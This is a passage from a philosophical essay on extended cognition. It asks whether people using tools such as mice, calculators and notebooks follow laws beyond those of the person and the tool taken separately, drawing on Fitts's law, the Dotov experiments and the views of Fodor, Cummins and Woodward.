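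That is a regularity of the whole system, but it may not be an additional law. Hutchins explains the new arrangement by the small adjustments each sailor made when a number came late or in an awkward form. If we had known how each sailor responded to the others, and who could talk to whom, we might have been able to predict the arrangement. Hutchins's generalisations are also qualitative. They give a ship's designer good reason to study how the stations communicate, but the designer can't use them to predict how many errors a given layout will produce.

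In *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, Hutchins objects that Clark leaves the brain in charge of assembling these systems while arguing that the assembled systems extend beyond it. Hutchins attributes much of the assembly to cultural practices, such as the navy's procedures for fixing a position. If he is right, regularities found in navigation teams should hold only where people have learned similar procedures.

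### One set of equations for a person and a tool

Researchers who take the dynamical approach try to state quantitative laws. They choose a few quantities that describe a whole system, and write equations for how these change over time. If *x* describes the person and *y* the tool, the equations have the form

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *y*).

The change in each depends on the state of both, so we have to solve the equations together.

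The best-known success of this approach involves no tool. If you wag your two index fingers from side to side, you can move them as mirror images of each other (in phase) or in parallel, like windscreen wipers (anti-phase). When people start in parallel and speed up, they suddenly switch to the mirror-image pattern. If *φ* is the difference in phase between the fingers, the standard model is

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*,

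where *a* and *b* are positive and *b* becomes smaller relative to *a* as the fingers speed up. The mirror-image pattern (*φ* = 0) is always stable, but the parallel one (*φ* = π) is stable only while *b* is greater than *a*/4. The time it takes to recover from a small nudge in the parallel pattern is proportional to 1/(4*b* − *a*). With *a* = 1, this is 1/3 when *b* = 1, but 5 when *b* = 0.3. The model therefore predicts that recovery will become much slower just before the pattern breaks down. Kelso, Scholz and Schoner (1988), in *Dynamics governs switching among pattern*, report that experimenters observed this slowing, along with larger fluctuations, around the switch.

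The equation describes a relation between two moving things and has no terms for muscles or nerves. Theorists used it to predict effects that experimenters could look for. An equally successful equation for a person and a tool would describe an impressive system-level regularity.

It still might not be an additional law. Clark argues that a person's interactions with pens, paper and graphics programs may be so complex and nonlinear that we can't understand the whole by studying each part and adding up the results. But a whole can follow from its parts in other ways. Two stars that orbit each other have to be treated together, and their orbits follow from the law of gravity. If we could learn *f* by studying the person with other tools, and *g* by studying the tool alone, then the solution to the two equations together would follow from the parts. There would be an additional law only if we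 had to learn *f* again for every new tool.

### The mouse that malfunctions

Supporters of the dynamical approach have also experimented on people using tools. *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) takes its hypothesis from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger observed that someone hammering smoothly attends to what they are building and hardly notices the hammer, which is "ready-to-hand". If the hammer turns out to be too heavy or the nails too soft, the hammer becomes "unready-to-hand", and the person has to attend to it. Dotov and his colleagues inferred that a tool is part of the user's cognitive system while it works well and stops being part of it when it malfunctions.

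Six students played a computer game in which they used a mouse to herd a dot that kept running away from the pointer. Its position in each frame was

*t*ₙ₊₁ = *t*ₙ + *a*(*t*ₙ − *p*ₙ₊₁) + *bη*,

where *t* is the position of the dot, *p* is the position of the pointer, *η* is random noise, and *a* and *b* are constants that the experimenters chose. The students had to keep the dot near the centre of the screen while counting backwards by threes out loud. Each played six one-minute trials. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around at random near its proper position for three seconds, and then worked normally again.

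The experimenters tracked each student's hand and calculated its sideways acceleration. They then measured how far the acceleration at one moment was related to the acceleration much earlier, using a method called detrended fluctuation analysis. It involves adding up the values in a recording to make a running total, cutting this into windows of *n* measurements, fitting a straight line in each window, and finding the typical distance *F* of the data from these lines. Repeating this with windows of different sizes often gives

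*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^*α*.

If each value is independent of the earlier ones (white noise), *α* is 0.5, and windows four times as long give fluctuations twice as large. If *α* is 1, the fluctuations are four times as large. This second pattern, called pink or 1/*f* noise, means that the effects of early movements die away very slowly.

The experimenters adopted a theory that 1/*f* noise is a sign of an "interaction-dominant" system, whose parts continually change one another's behavior. In a "component-dominant" system, each part has a fixed function. The experimenters therefore predicted something close to 1/*f* noise while the mouse worked and white noise while it didn't.

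The exponent was clearly above 0.5 before and after the malfunction. During the malfunction it fell significantly but stayed just above 0.5. The experimenters say they had hoped for a complete change to white noise. Their method may have hidden part of the change, because they analysed the recordings in five-second blocks, and any block that included the three-second malfunction also included at least two seconds of normal play.

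A second experiment tested whether the malfunction drew people's attention. Thirteen people played a similar game, with a malfunction that lasted six seconds. The experimenters excluded two who let the dot escape and two who forgot to start counting again. The other nine counted more slowly while the mouse malfunctioned, then returned to their earlier pace. The experimenters attributed the slowdown to a shift of attention, though they accept that it could have other causes.

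The first experiment suggests that the hand movements of someone using a familiar tool have long-range correlations, which weaken when the tool malfunctions. This regularity concerns the person and the tool together, and the experimenters found it by deliberately changing the tool. But it could have a simple explanation. The malfunction consisted of random jumps, and anyone who tries to correct for random jumps will probably move more randomly, whether or not the mouse was part of their cognitive system. The experimenters wrote the rules of the game, so they already had an exact law for the tool. To test the simple explanation, one could build a model of how people correct errors with some other device and feed it the jumps from this experiment. If the model showed the same drop in *α*, the regularity would follow from separate descriptions of the person and the tool.

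### Later tests

A year later the same researchers conceded that component-dominant systems can also produce 1/*f*-like noise. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, therefore reanalysed the recordings with a measure they considered more reliable. A signal is "multifractal" if its small and large fluctuations grow at different rates, so that many exponents are needed to describe it. The researchers took a wide range of exponents as evidence that a system is interaction-dominant. The average width of the range was 0.236 before the malfunction and 0.202 during it, a significant difference in the predicted direction.

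But the width didn't recover. It was 0.199 after the mouse began working again. Nie and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggest that the malfunction was tiring. If the width shows whether the mouse is part of the system, the mouse was still outside it well after the repair, although *α* had returned to normal. Or the width may simply fall during a minute of play, with or without a malfunction. The researchers argue against fatigue and learning because they found no significant difference between earlier and later trials, but this doesn't rule out a change within each trial, where the "before" period always comes first. Trials of the same length with a mouse that never malfunctioned would help separate these explanations.

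*Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017) reports two further experiments. People again steered erratic objects to a target while doing a second task, this time with a strong disturbance. The second experiment replicated the first, and the multifractal measures again pointed to a weaker connection between user and tool during the disturbance. This makes it less likely that the original result, from six students, was due to chance. However, two of the three original researchers led the work, so it isn't an independent test.

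Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, tested two other tools. Participants stood in front of a doorway set to widths from 40 to 75 centimetres and judged whether they could walk through it without turning their shoulders. They judged by sight, and also while blindfolded, using either a wooden rod or an Enactive Torch, a handheld device that makes a wristband vibrate more strongly when a surface is nearer. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, participants were about equally accurate with all three methods, though less confident with the rod and the torch.

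The new analysis covered the movements of 19 participants. Their hand movements were self-similar with both tools and at every doorway width, meaning that short and long stretches of movement had a similar statistical structure. Since the two tools were quite different, this is some evidence against the idea that people with different tools have nothing interesting in common.

Self-similarity is weaker evidence that the person and tool are one system. Favela and colleagues reason that healthy single systems show self-similarity, so a person and a tool that show it probably form a single system too. But hearts and nervous systems show self-similarity without any tool. A hand might well show it too, and could then show the same pattern when it happened to be holding a rod. To show that the rod matters, we would need to find a difference in self-similarity between people who use it to explore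 and people who merely hold it or move an empty hand.

A person and a tool could also form one system without forming one cognitive system. Clark compares the connection between a person and a tool with the connections between the two halves of the brain, which help explain why the halves belong to one larger processor. In a blog post, *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), Aizawa replied that such a connection may show that something belongs to you, but not what sort of thing it is. Nie and colleagues skip the step from one system to one cognitive system when they conclude that their results directly support extended cognition. Whether the system is cognitive matters less for laws, because a person and a computer mouse could obey an additional law whether or not we call the mouse cognitive.

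### Networks that use symbols

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who also defends extended cognition, tries to name a narrower category that includes both brains and tools. Rupert had argued that detailed definitions of memory exclude notebooks, while loose ones explain too little. Wheeler replies in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas* (2015) by turning from memory to language, mathematics and formal deduction. He borrows a model from the philosopher William Bechtel, in which a network inside the head that is good at recognising patterns learns to use written symbols outside it in ways that follow their strict grammar.

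Wheeler calls the combination an extended physical symbol system. The term "physical symbol system" comes from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that any suitably organised machine for combining symbols by rules could be intelligent. Wheeler needs only the weaker claim that such a system is enough for certain abilities. In detail, each combination of network and symbols has the kind of structure that psychologists already study. At a coarser level, the combinations used for different abilities share rules and symbol structures, so he thinks they pass Rupert's "tweak and extend" test.

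A language model that writes expressions for a calculator has a similar form, which makes Wheeler's category more promising for AI agents than one that includes string around a finger. But he assumes that any problems with treating Bechtel's combination as a single symbol system can be solved, and Bechtel seems to have placed the thinking inside the head. Wheeler also describes a group of systems that might share laws without stating a law that relates any two quantities, such as the length of a proof and the chance of a mistake.

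Wheeler also discusses the philosopher Mark Sprevak's objection that extended cognition counts far too much as part of the mind. Your computer might contain a program you have never used or heard of that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar. If a Martian had the same program in its head, we might count it as part of the Martian's mind, and then it seems that we should count yours as part of your mind. Wheeler replies that the program wouldn't belong to the Martian's mind either, because nothing else in the Martian's thinking uses it. We can use this test to decide which tools belong to a system, but not to predict how the system will behave.

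### From a possible law to an actual one

In another blog post, *Clark's "Material Surrogacy" 2* (2010), Aizawa complained that Clark had again argued only that cognition could extend beyond the head, which Adams and Aizawa had accepted in 2001. The same complaint applies to most of the arguments about laws. Geochemistry, the mixed brain and the hippocampus story give reasons not to rule out laws governing people with tools, but none contains such a law. The measurements of hand movements come closer, although it is unclear what they show.

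Clark's best reply rests on an experiment by Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu, who asked people to program a simulated video recorder. The channel, start time and other details were in a window below the controls. Some people could see them at a glance, while others had to move the mouse and click to uncover them. A third group had memorised the details. People tended to use whichever source was quicker, and differences of a fraction of a second affected their choice. They would even rely on an imperfect memory when perfect information on the screen took longer to reach.

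In its simplest form, the rule is that people either recall something or look it up, whichever is faster. If recall takes 500 milliseconds and a glance at the screen takes 300, they should look, but if uncovering the information takes another 600 milliseconds, they should switch to memory. Other researchers had proposed that people rely on the outside world instead of memory whenever they can. The two hypotheses predict different choices, so experiments can decide between them. Clark sees this kind of dispute as a sign that a science of people with tools has already begun.

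The rule is an interesting regularity that could apply to notebooks, phones and card files as well as to screens. It is good evidence that Adams and Aizawa were too pessimistic in thinking there was almost no chance of finding interesting regularities across memory aids. It is much weaker evidence for an additional law, because someone could predict what people will do with the recorder by timing recall in one experiment and mouse clicks in another, and assuming that people generally like to save time. Adams and Aizawa would have more to explain if people's choices with one kind of tool regularly departed from such predictions, and nothing known about their memory or the tool accounted for the difference.

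## The reply that laws are the wrong test

Clark and his allies answer Adams and Aizawa by looking for regularities in how people behave with tools. Another reply is that scientists can explain and predict a great deal without the kind of laws Adams and Aizawa ask for, so laws are the wrong test. Most philosophers who developed this reply were writing about psychology and economics, so we have to work out what their arguments imply for tools.

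### Laws about things with nothing physical in common

By Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used this law to argue that economists can find laws that can't be stated in the vocabulary of physics. People have paid each other with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list of alternatives. It would be an extraordinary accident if everything on that list belonged to a single category in physics.

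Suppose that the economic law is *S*₁ → *S*₂, meaning that situations of one kind bring about situations of another. In physical terms, the first kind corresponds to a list

*S*₁ ↔ *P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ₙ,

and *S*₂ corresponds to another list. If the economic law has no exceptions, then each item on the first list leads to some item on the second, by a physical law of its own. If one item doesn't, the economic law has an exception even though the physical laws have none. Economists could avoid exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general law of money left. Similarly, a separate psychology for every brand of notebook might be very accurate, but it would contain nothing general about notebooks.

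Adams and Aizawa had already conceded, with their example of oscillators, that things that work differently can share a law. Fodor adds the condition that these things must share whatever properties make them members of the kind. For example, people accept both shell beads and cheques as payment, and Gresham's law depends on that shared role.

Many true descriptions don't pick out a kind of thing that any science has laws about. Fodor's example is things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Joining two laws with "or" doesn't always make another law either. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but Fodor denies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

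"Memory aid" looks more like "sunlight or friction" than like "money". A string around a finger only prompts its owner, and an address book only records information. Both help people remember, but sharing that benefit doesn't mean they interact with the user in the same way. If we found one rule for prompts and another for records, joining them with "or" wouldn't give us a law of memory aids.

"Record" is a better candidate. Paper lists, card files and databases all hold information until somebody looks it up, and looking it up takes time. These shared properties are enough to state the rule that Gray and Fu's experiment suggests, that people use their memory or the record, whichever is faster. Fodor admits that his account is circular here, because he identifies the kinds in a science by the laws they appear in. We therefore have to find out whether rules like this one hold before we can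 decide whether records form a kind, since thinking about the word isn't enough.

Designers write down part of a software tool's role in advance. Two search services can work differently inside but accept the same API requests, so a harness can replace one with the other. An AI agent might still behave differently after the swap, since one service could return worse results or take longer.

Fodor's argument removes one reason to doubt that there are laws of tool use, but it doesn't add a law. On his account, separate physical laws explain why each form of money obeys the economic law. A rule that held for both paper and screens might likewise follow from the parts in each case. Many philosophers took Fodor's type of argument to show that physics can't explain the laws of higher-level sciences, but Sober (1999) criticises it in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*.

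### Taking a capacity apart

When people watch a mouth form one consonant while listening to another, they often hear something like the one the mouth seems to be making. This regularity, called the McGurk effect, is well confirmed, but citing it doesn't explain why someone misheard a consonant. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that nearly all psychological laws likewise describe what happens without explaining why.

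Cummins is attacking Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's 1948 view that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law and the starting conditions. He thinks this view confuses explaining with predicting. Sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation didn't improve the predictions. Conversely, we understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but we have no hope of predicting its path.

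If Cummins is right, Adams and Aizawa are comparing tool use with the wrong part of psychology. People's better recall of the first and last items of a list is an effect, so it needs to be explained. Even if people with notebooks showed no comparable effects, we would still need to explain how they remember so much.

Cummins holds that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. They can do this by breaking a capacity into simpler ones and showing how these fit together, much as a factory divides production into simple jobs. He calls this functional analysis. For example, a person's capacity to multiply 27 by 32 on paper breaks down into capacities such as multiplying 2 by 7 and adding 5 and 1 (the tens digits in the final sum, 54 + 810). These are capacities of the whole person and needn't correspond to separate parts of the brain.

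We can do the same for a person with a calculator:

1. The person decides to use the calculator and turns the problem into six key presses: 2, 7, ×, 3, 2 and =.
2. The calculator stores the numbers, multiplies them and displays 864.
3. The person reads the display, perhaps checks that the answer is near 30 × 30 = 900, and writes it down.

None of these steps requires the person to multiply 2 by 7, so the analysis explains how someone who has forgotten their times tables can still get the right answer. It also leads us to expect that longer problems will slow down someone with a calculator much less than someone working on paper. To multiply two numbers of *d* digits each, the person with the calculator presses 2*d* + 2 keys, whereas the person working on paper has to find *d*² products of single digits. Going from two digits to four raises the number of key presses from 6 to 10, but the number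 of products from 4 to 16.

The mistakes should differ too. Someone who swaps the first two digits on the calculator will get 72 × 32 = 2,304. Someone who works on paper and forgets to carry the 1 from 2 × 7 will get 854. Cummins describes how side effects like these, including how long a calculation takes, can reveal the method. A machine that multiplies by repeated addition takes twice as long to find 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*, but a machine that uses the school method doesn't, because 12 and 24 have the same number of digits.

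We have now explained a good deal about people with calculators without first finding a law about them. But the explanation uses only what the person can do, what the calculator can do, and the order in which they do it, as Adams and Aizawa would expect. Cummins gives us a reason not to demand laws, but his argument doesn't support the claim that there are additional ones.

He gives laws of tool use the same status as the laws of psychology. He describes psychological laws as "laws in situ", which hold only for a particular kind of system because of what it consists of and how it is organised. A law about people with calculators would also be of this kind, and it would be no less respectable than a law about memory just because it applied to an unusual combination of things.

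We can use the three steps of the functional analysis to work out which mistakes are possible, but not how often people make them. An employer who wants to know how many wrong invoices to expect still needs to measure the error rate.

### How far a regularity holds

A falling barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but forcing the needle up won't prevent the storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. If we repeatedly set the needle at random and fixed it there, the link between readings and storms would disappear. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) uses such cases to separate regularities that explain from those that don't.

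Setting the needle in this way is an intervention. An intervention on *X* changes *X* so that if *Y* also changes, it does so only because *X* did. The intervention must not affect *Y* by another route or be correlated with other causes of *Y*. Suppose we give half of a group faster calculators to find out whether these make people more accurate. If the faster calculators also have bigger keys, we haven't properly intervened on speed, because the keys might improve accuracy by themselves.

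A generalisation about *X* and *Y* is invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it mentions. Woodward thinks a generalisation needs invariance to explain, whether or not we call it a law. We can use an invariant generalisation to work out how *Y* would have differed if *X* had been different. It can have exceptions, and it can be limited to a certain period or place. Invariance comes in degrees, because one generalisation can hold under more changes than another.

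Woodward takes an example of a rule that holds only in a narrow range of conditions from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Suppose that each extra centimetre you press a car's accelerator raises its steady speed by 30 kilometres an hour on a flat, dry road. You could use this rule to drive at a chosen speed, and it would explain why the car is doing 60 and not 90. But the rule would fail on a hill, in a strong headwind, with different fuel or after a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs. Hitchcock and Woodward later classed explanations like this as genuine but shallow.

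The principle of the lever has a much wider range. If you press with force *F*₁ at a distance *d*₁ from the pivot, the force *F*₂ at a distance *d*₂ on the other side is given by

*F*₁*d*₁ = *F*₂*d*₂.

If you squeeze the handles of lopping shears with 100 newtons at 60 centimetres from the pivot, the blades press with 1,200 newtons at 5 centimetres from it. The lever equation still holds if we lengthen the handles, replace steel with aluminium or give the shears to someone else, as long as nothing bends too far.

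The lever equation still holds when the handle changes because handle length is one of its variables. The same could be true of rules about people with tools. A clerk's average time per key press on one keypad would be a poor guide to their speed on another. A rule that people use the faster of two sources of information is more likely to hold when they switch from a notebook to a screen, because it already includes the speed of each source.

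A regularity can also stop holding when people learn about it. Economists once observed that unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve, so governments seemed able to reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Robert Lucas objected that this would work only while employers and workers mistook a general rise in prices for a change that favoured them. Once they noticed the mistake, unemployment would return to its old level. The same could happen with tools. If a car's warning light makes drivers brake sooner in a short trial, a manufacturer might set it to come on twice as often, and drivers might then learn to ignore it.

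Woodward distinguishes a generalisation's invariance, the range of changes under which it holds, from the number of things it covers. A rule about the only spring of its type in the universe could hold over a wide range of stretches and explain that spring's behaviour. Conversely, a rule that covered both plastic and copper springs wouldn't be more invariant for that reason, because we may have no way to turn a plastic spring into a copper one. Changing someone's tool is easier to make sense of. An experimenter can give the same person a different calculator, and a developer can give the same model a different search tool. But the new tool will usually differ from the old in several ways, so the experimenter may still have to vary those features one at a time.

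On Woodward's account, we should ask which changes a rule of tool use survives. This is a better question than whether the rule is a law, but answering it doesn't settle whether the rule follows from the parts. An engineer could derive the accelerator rule from how the engine works and the resistance of the air and road.

### Where a law belongs

Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of confusing interacting with a process and being part of it. In one of their examples, a strip of two metals inside a thermostat expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, switching the air conditioning on and off. The strip and the room affect each other, but the expansion of the strip doesn't extend into the room.

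Ross and Ladyman (2010), in *The Alleged Coupling-Constitution Fallacy and the Mature Sciences*, reject the distinction behind this accusation. They argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics don't use it, and that describing the expansion as "inside" the strip is an everyday container metaphor with no translation in any physical theory. This fits their wider philosophy, which a blog post, *The extended mind and coupling* (2015), summarises as the view that relations are more fundamental than objects. To understand a hydrogen atom, for example, we need the mathematical relations between the electron and the proton more than an account of each particle by itself.

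Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, replies that the strip plainly expands when it gets warmer and the room doesn't. If this makes no sense under Ross and Ladyman's rules of translation, he suggests, they should check the rules. He seems right about the thermostat, since a physicist can measure the strip's length and the room's size and find that only the strip has changed noticeably.

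But Ross and Ladyman's view is more plausible when applied to laws. How often the air conditioning comes on depends on the strip, the power of the cooler, the insulation of the room and the weather. An engineer can relate these quantities without deciding whether the relationship belongs to the strip or to the room. Likewise, if people think longer before each move when a machine is slow, we should expect them to do so whether we call this a law of the mind or a law of people with machines.

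It does matter whether the relationship follows from the parts. The engineer's does if separate tests of the strip, the cooler and the insulation are enough to calculate it. Whether a relationship follows from the parts doesn't depend on where a law is located, so the dispute about additional laws remains despite Ross and Ladyman's criticism.

### What carries over to the next tool

Someone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa could accept most of this and still insist on regularities. A perfect functional analysis of how people use one calculator will help with the next only if that one does the same job in a similar enough way. To know whether it does, we need categories that are projectible, meaning that what we find in some members gives us reason to expect it in others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next probably will too, but finding that one object near the Eiffel Tower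 is blue gives us no reason to expect that the next will be.

Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, traces this idea to the nineteenth-century philosophers William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought scientists should classify things so that they could make true generalisations about them. He thinks such classifications work when they reflect stable connections between causes and effects. If tools can't be classified in this way, nothing we learn about one will carry over to another. An AI agent with 100 software tools could use them in 4,950 pairs, and we would have to study each pair from scratch. Someone who rejects laws as the test would therefore still need generalisations that carry over from one tool to another.

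This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to predict how people will use new tools without finding any regularities. It is weaker against the claim that we can explain how they use a particular tool, because an explanation can be good even if it applies to nothing else, as Woodward's single spring shows.

Transfer is also easier to achieve than one law of all memory aids, because someone who has studied one database only needs to know what will be true of the next. Khalidi allows kinds to be loose groups with exceptions, and to depend on what their members do and how they relate to other things. He includes artificial things such as synthetic chemicals and AI systems, so groups of tools can qualify as kinds. To find out which groups do, we have to test whether predictions carry over from one tool to another.

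### What evidence could decide

The parties now disagree about three things that measurements could settle.

One question is whether a person or an AI agent using a tool shows regularities that the user and the tool don't explain on their own. Adams and Aizawa should expect predictions based on studying the user and the tool separately to succeed. Those who think the pair has its own laws should expect some of these predictions to keep failing. Fodor, Cummins and Woodward could accept either result, since none of their arguments depends on the pair having its own laws.

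Another question is whether the regularities survive a change of tool. They might survive fully, with the same equation and the same numbers, or partly, with the same equation but new numbers measured for the new tool. If each tool needs a new equation, Adams and Aizawa's pessimism about a science of tool use is justified. If one equation works for a whole class of tools, they could still say that it follows from the parts, but they would find it hard to argue that people with different tools have nothing interesting in common.

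People also disagree about whether the regularities hold beyond the data used to find them. Suppose we time people multiplying numbers of up to three digits on a calculator with an eight-digit display, and find that each key press adds about the same amount of time. The rule might fit all of our data and still fail for two five-digit numbers, because their product has at least nine digits, too many for the display. We can look for such failures with a held-out test, which checks the rule on cases we didn't use to fit it. Scaling laws, the equations that researchers fit to the performance of AI models, need the same check. Anyone who claims to have found a regularity of tool use should be willing to say in advance which new cases it covers and what result would show that it doesn't cover them.

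## What measurements of people using tools show

For more than seventy years, psychologists and engineers have measured how people handle tools, usually to design better controls. Few of them were interested in where the mind ends, but we can use their results to test Adams and Aizawa's claim by checking whether each result follows from separate studies of the person and the tool.

### Pointing at a target

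People take longer to hit a target that is small or far away. According to Fitts's law, the average time for a quick, aimed movement is

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(2*A*/*W*),

where *A* is the distance to the centre of the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from data. They call the logarithm the index of difficulty and measure it in bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit, and so adds *b* seconds.

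Drawing on information theory, the psychologist Paul Fitts treated hitting a narrow target as producing one movement out of many possible ones, and proposed that people can do this at a roughly constant number of bits per second. *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (Fitts, 1954) tested the proposal on 16 college men, who tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus. The plates were between a quarter of an inch and 2 inches wide, and their centres were between 2 and 16 inches apart. The stylus weighed an ounce on the first day and a pound on the second.

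Fitts himself reported rates in bits per second, and later researchers fitted the straight line. In *Detailed Analysis*, the computer scientist Scott MacKenzie fits it to Fitts's averages. In milliseconds, he gets

light stylus: *T* = 12.8 + 94.7 × bits

heavy stylus: *T* = −6.2 + 104.8 × bits.

For plates 8 inches apart and a quarter of an inch wide, 2*A*/*W* is 64, so the difficulty is 6 bits. The equation for the light stylus gives 581 milliseconds, and the men took 580. The equation for the heavy stylus gives 623, and they took 649. The fit is much worse for very easy movements. When the plates were 2 inches wide and 2 inches apart, the difficulty was 1 bit. The equation for the light stylus gives about 108 milliseconds for this movement, but the men took 180. MacKenzie gets a closer fit by using log₂(*A*/*W* + 1) instead, so we should treat Fitts's original formula as an approximation.

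The heavy stylus weighed 16 times as much as the light one, but its slope was only 11% steeper. The extra weight slowed movements mainly over long distances. In Fitts's data, it added at most 14 milliseconds to 2-inch movements, but between 25 and 50 milliseconds to 16-inch movements. Practice may have hidden part of the effect, because all the men used the heavy stylus second.

Fitts concluded that the main limit was how fast the nervous system can organise and monitor a movement, not muscle strength. If he was right, his law describes people, and it appears in experiments with a stylus because a person is moving the stylus. We would also expect the extra time from mechanics, since the arm has to speed up and stop a heavier object. Adams and Aizawa could accept all of this.

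### From the stylus to the mouse and the keyboard

*Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (Card, English and Burr, 1978) tested Fitts's law on devices that connect hand movements to their effects less directly than a stylus does. Students selected highlighted words on a screen with a mouse, with a stiff joystick that moved the cursor faster the harder they pushed it, with arrow keys (step keys), and with keys that jumped by a character, word, line or paragraph (text keys). The results came from only four students, after the researchers excluded a fifth who was very slow, but each of the four practised with each device for 1,200 to 1,800 trials.

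The researchers used log₂(*A*/*W* + 0.5) as their index of difficulty, which changes the intercept much more than the slope. This table compares their equations with those for the two styluses.

| Tool | Time in seconds | Does it follow Fitts's law? |
|---|---|---|
| Light stylus | 0.01 + 0.095 × bits | Yes |
| Heavy stylus | −0.01 + 0.105 × bits | Yes, with slightly different constants |
| Mouse | 1.03 + 0.096 × bits | Yes, with a new intercept |
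| Joystick | 0.99 + 0.220 × bits | Roughly, with a new slope |
| Step keys | 0.98 + 0.074 × steps | No |
| Text keys | 0.66 + 0.209 × key presses | No |

The intercept for the mouse is a second longer partly because it includes adjusting the grip and pressing the button. But the slope is almost the same as for the light stylus. Card and colleagues had expected this, because many studies of hand movements had found slopes near 0.1 seconds per bit.

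This is because the mouse scales distance and width equally. The cursor in this experiment moved two centimetres for every centimetre that the mouse moved. If a target is 16 centimetres away and 1 centimetre wide on the screen, the hand has to move 8 centimetres and stop within a range half a centimetre wide. The ratio of distance to width is 16 both on the screen and for the hand, so the difficulty is the same. Someone who knew Fitts's law for the hand and the design of the mouse could therefore have predicted the slope for the two together. The prediction would fail if the cursor moved so far for each movement of the hand that a slight tremor carried it off the target, but someone could work out that limit from the parts as well.

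Card and colleagues also checked their equation against an experiment that English, Engelbart and Berman had reported in 1967. They assumed that the targets there were about 8 centimetres away and that a character was 0.246 centimetres wide. For a single character the index is log₂(8/0.246 + 0.5), or about 5.04 bits, so the equation gives

1.03 + 0.096 × 5.04 ≈ 1.51 seconds.

Reaching for the mouse added 0.36 seconds, for a total of 1.87, compared with 1.93 in the earlier experiment. For five-character words, the predicted time was 1.66 seconds and the measured time was 1.68. This is a held-out test of the kind described earlier, although the distance was a guess. If the true distance was 4 centimetres, each prediction would be about a tenth of a second too high.

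The joystick is harder to explain in terms of its parts. When Card and colleagues looked at each distance separately, they found that the slope was again about 0.1, but the intercept rose from 1.05 seconds for targets 1 centimetre away to 1.68 seconds for targets 16 centimetres away. They attributed this to how the joystick responded to force. The cursor didn't move until the student pushed with about 4 newtons, and its top speed was about 40 centimetres a second. Even at that speed, the extra 15 centimetres would take almost 0.4 seconds, more than half of the 0.63-second rise. To predict the rest, we would need to know how hard people push and how early they ease off to avoid overshooting.

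With the step keys, the time depended on the number of steps, not on the logarithm of the distance. Moving 4 centimetres along a line took about 16 steps, or 2.2 seconds by the equation, while moving 8 centimetres took about 33 steps, or 3.4 seconds. With the mouse, the same increase in distance would add only about 0.1 seconds. Beyond about 40 steps, the number of steps no longer predicted the time well, probably because people could then save time with a key that sent the cursor to the top left corner.

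The slopes for the keys also have simple explanations. When a student held down a step key, the cursor moved one character every 0.067 seconds, close to the measured 0.074 seconds per step, so the tool limits the speed. Text keys took 0.209 seconds per press, about how fast people type random words, so the limit there is the user's typing speed.

None of these equations looks like an additional law, but one form of equation covers both styluses and mice. Fitts found a similar pattern in two further experiments, in which people moved washers between pegs and pins between holes. Adams and Aizawa's remarks about a "motley" of tools would lead us to expect less regularity than this. In Woodward's terms, the relationship is invariant under many changes of tool, but it no longer holds when keys replace continuous movement.

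### Adding up the steps

People usually do more with a computer than point at one thing. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed that the time an expert takes for a routine task is simply the sum of the times for its steps:

*T* = keying + pointing + homing + drawing + mental preparation + system response.

*Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, a short guide adapted from a book by the interface designer Jef Raskin, gives 0.2 seconds for pressing a key or mouse button, 1.1 seconds for pointing, 0.4 seconds for moving the hand between the keyboard and the mouse (called homing), and 1.35 seconds for mental preparation.

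Suppose we want to compare two ways of deleting a phrase, starting with both hands on the keyboard. We can select the phrase by clicking at its beginning and shift-clicking at its end, then press delete. That takes

1. 0.4 seconds to reach the mouse;
2. 1.1 to point at the beginning of the phrase and 0.2 to click;
3. 1.1 to point at the end and 0.4 to press shift and click;
4. 0.4 to return to the keyboard and 0.2 to press delete.

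The total is 3.8 seconds plus mental preparation. Alternatively, we can click at the end of the phrase, return to the keyboard, and press delete once per character. For *n* characters, that takes 2.1 + 0.2*n* seconds plus mental preparation. If both methods need the same preparation, the second is faster only for phrases of up to 8 characters.

John and Kieras (1994), in *The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques*, use the same two methods to illustrate how an expert might choose between them. The user in their example switches to selecting the phrase when it is longer than 8 characters. They present this as an illustration, not a measurement, so the agreement isn't evidence for the model. It does show how a rule for choosing between methods could follow from the step times.

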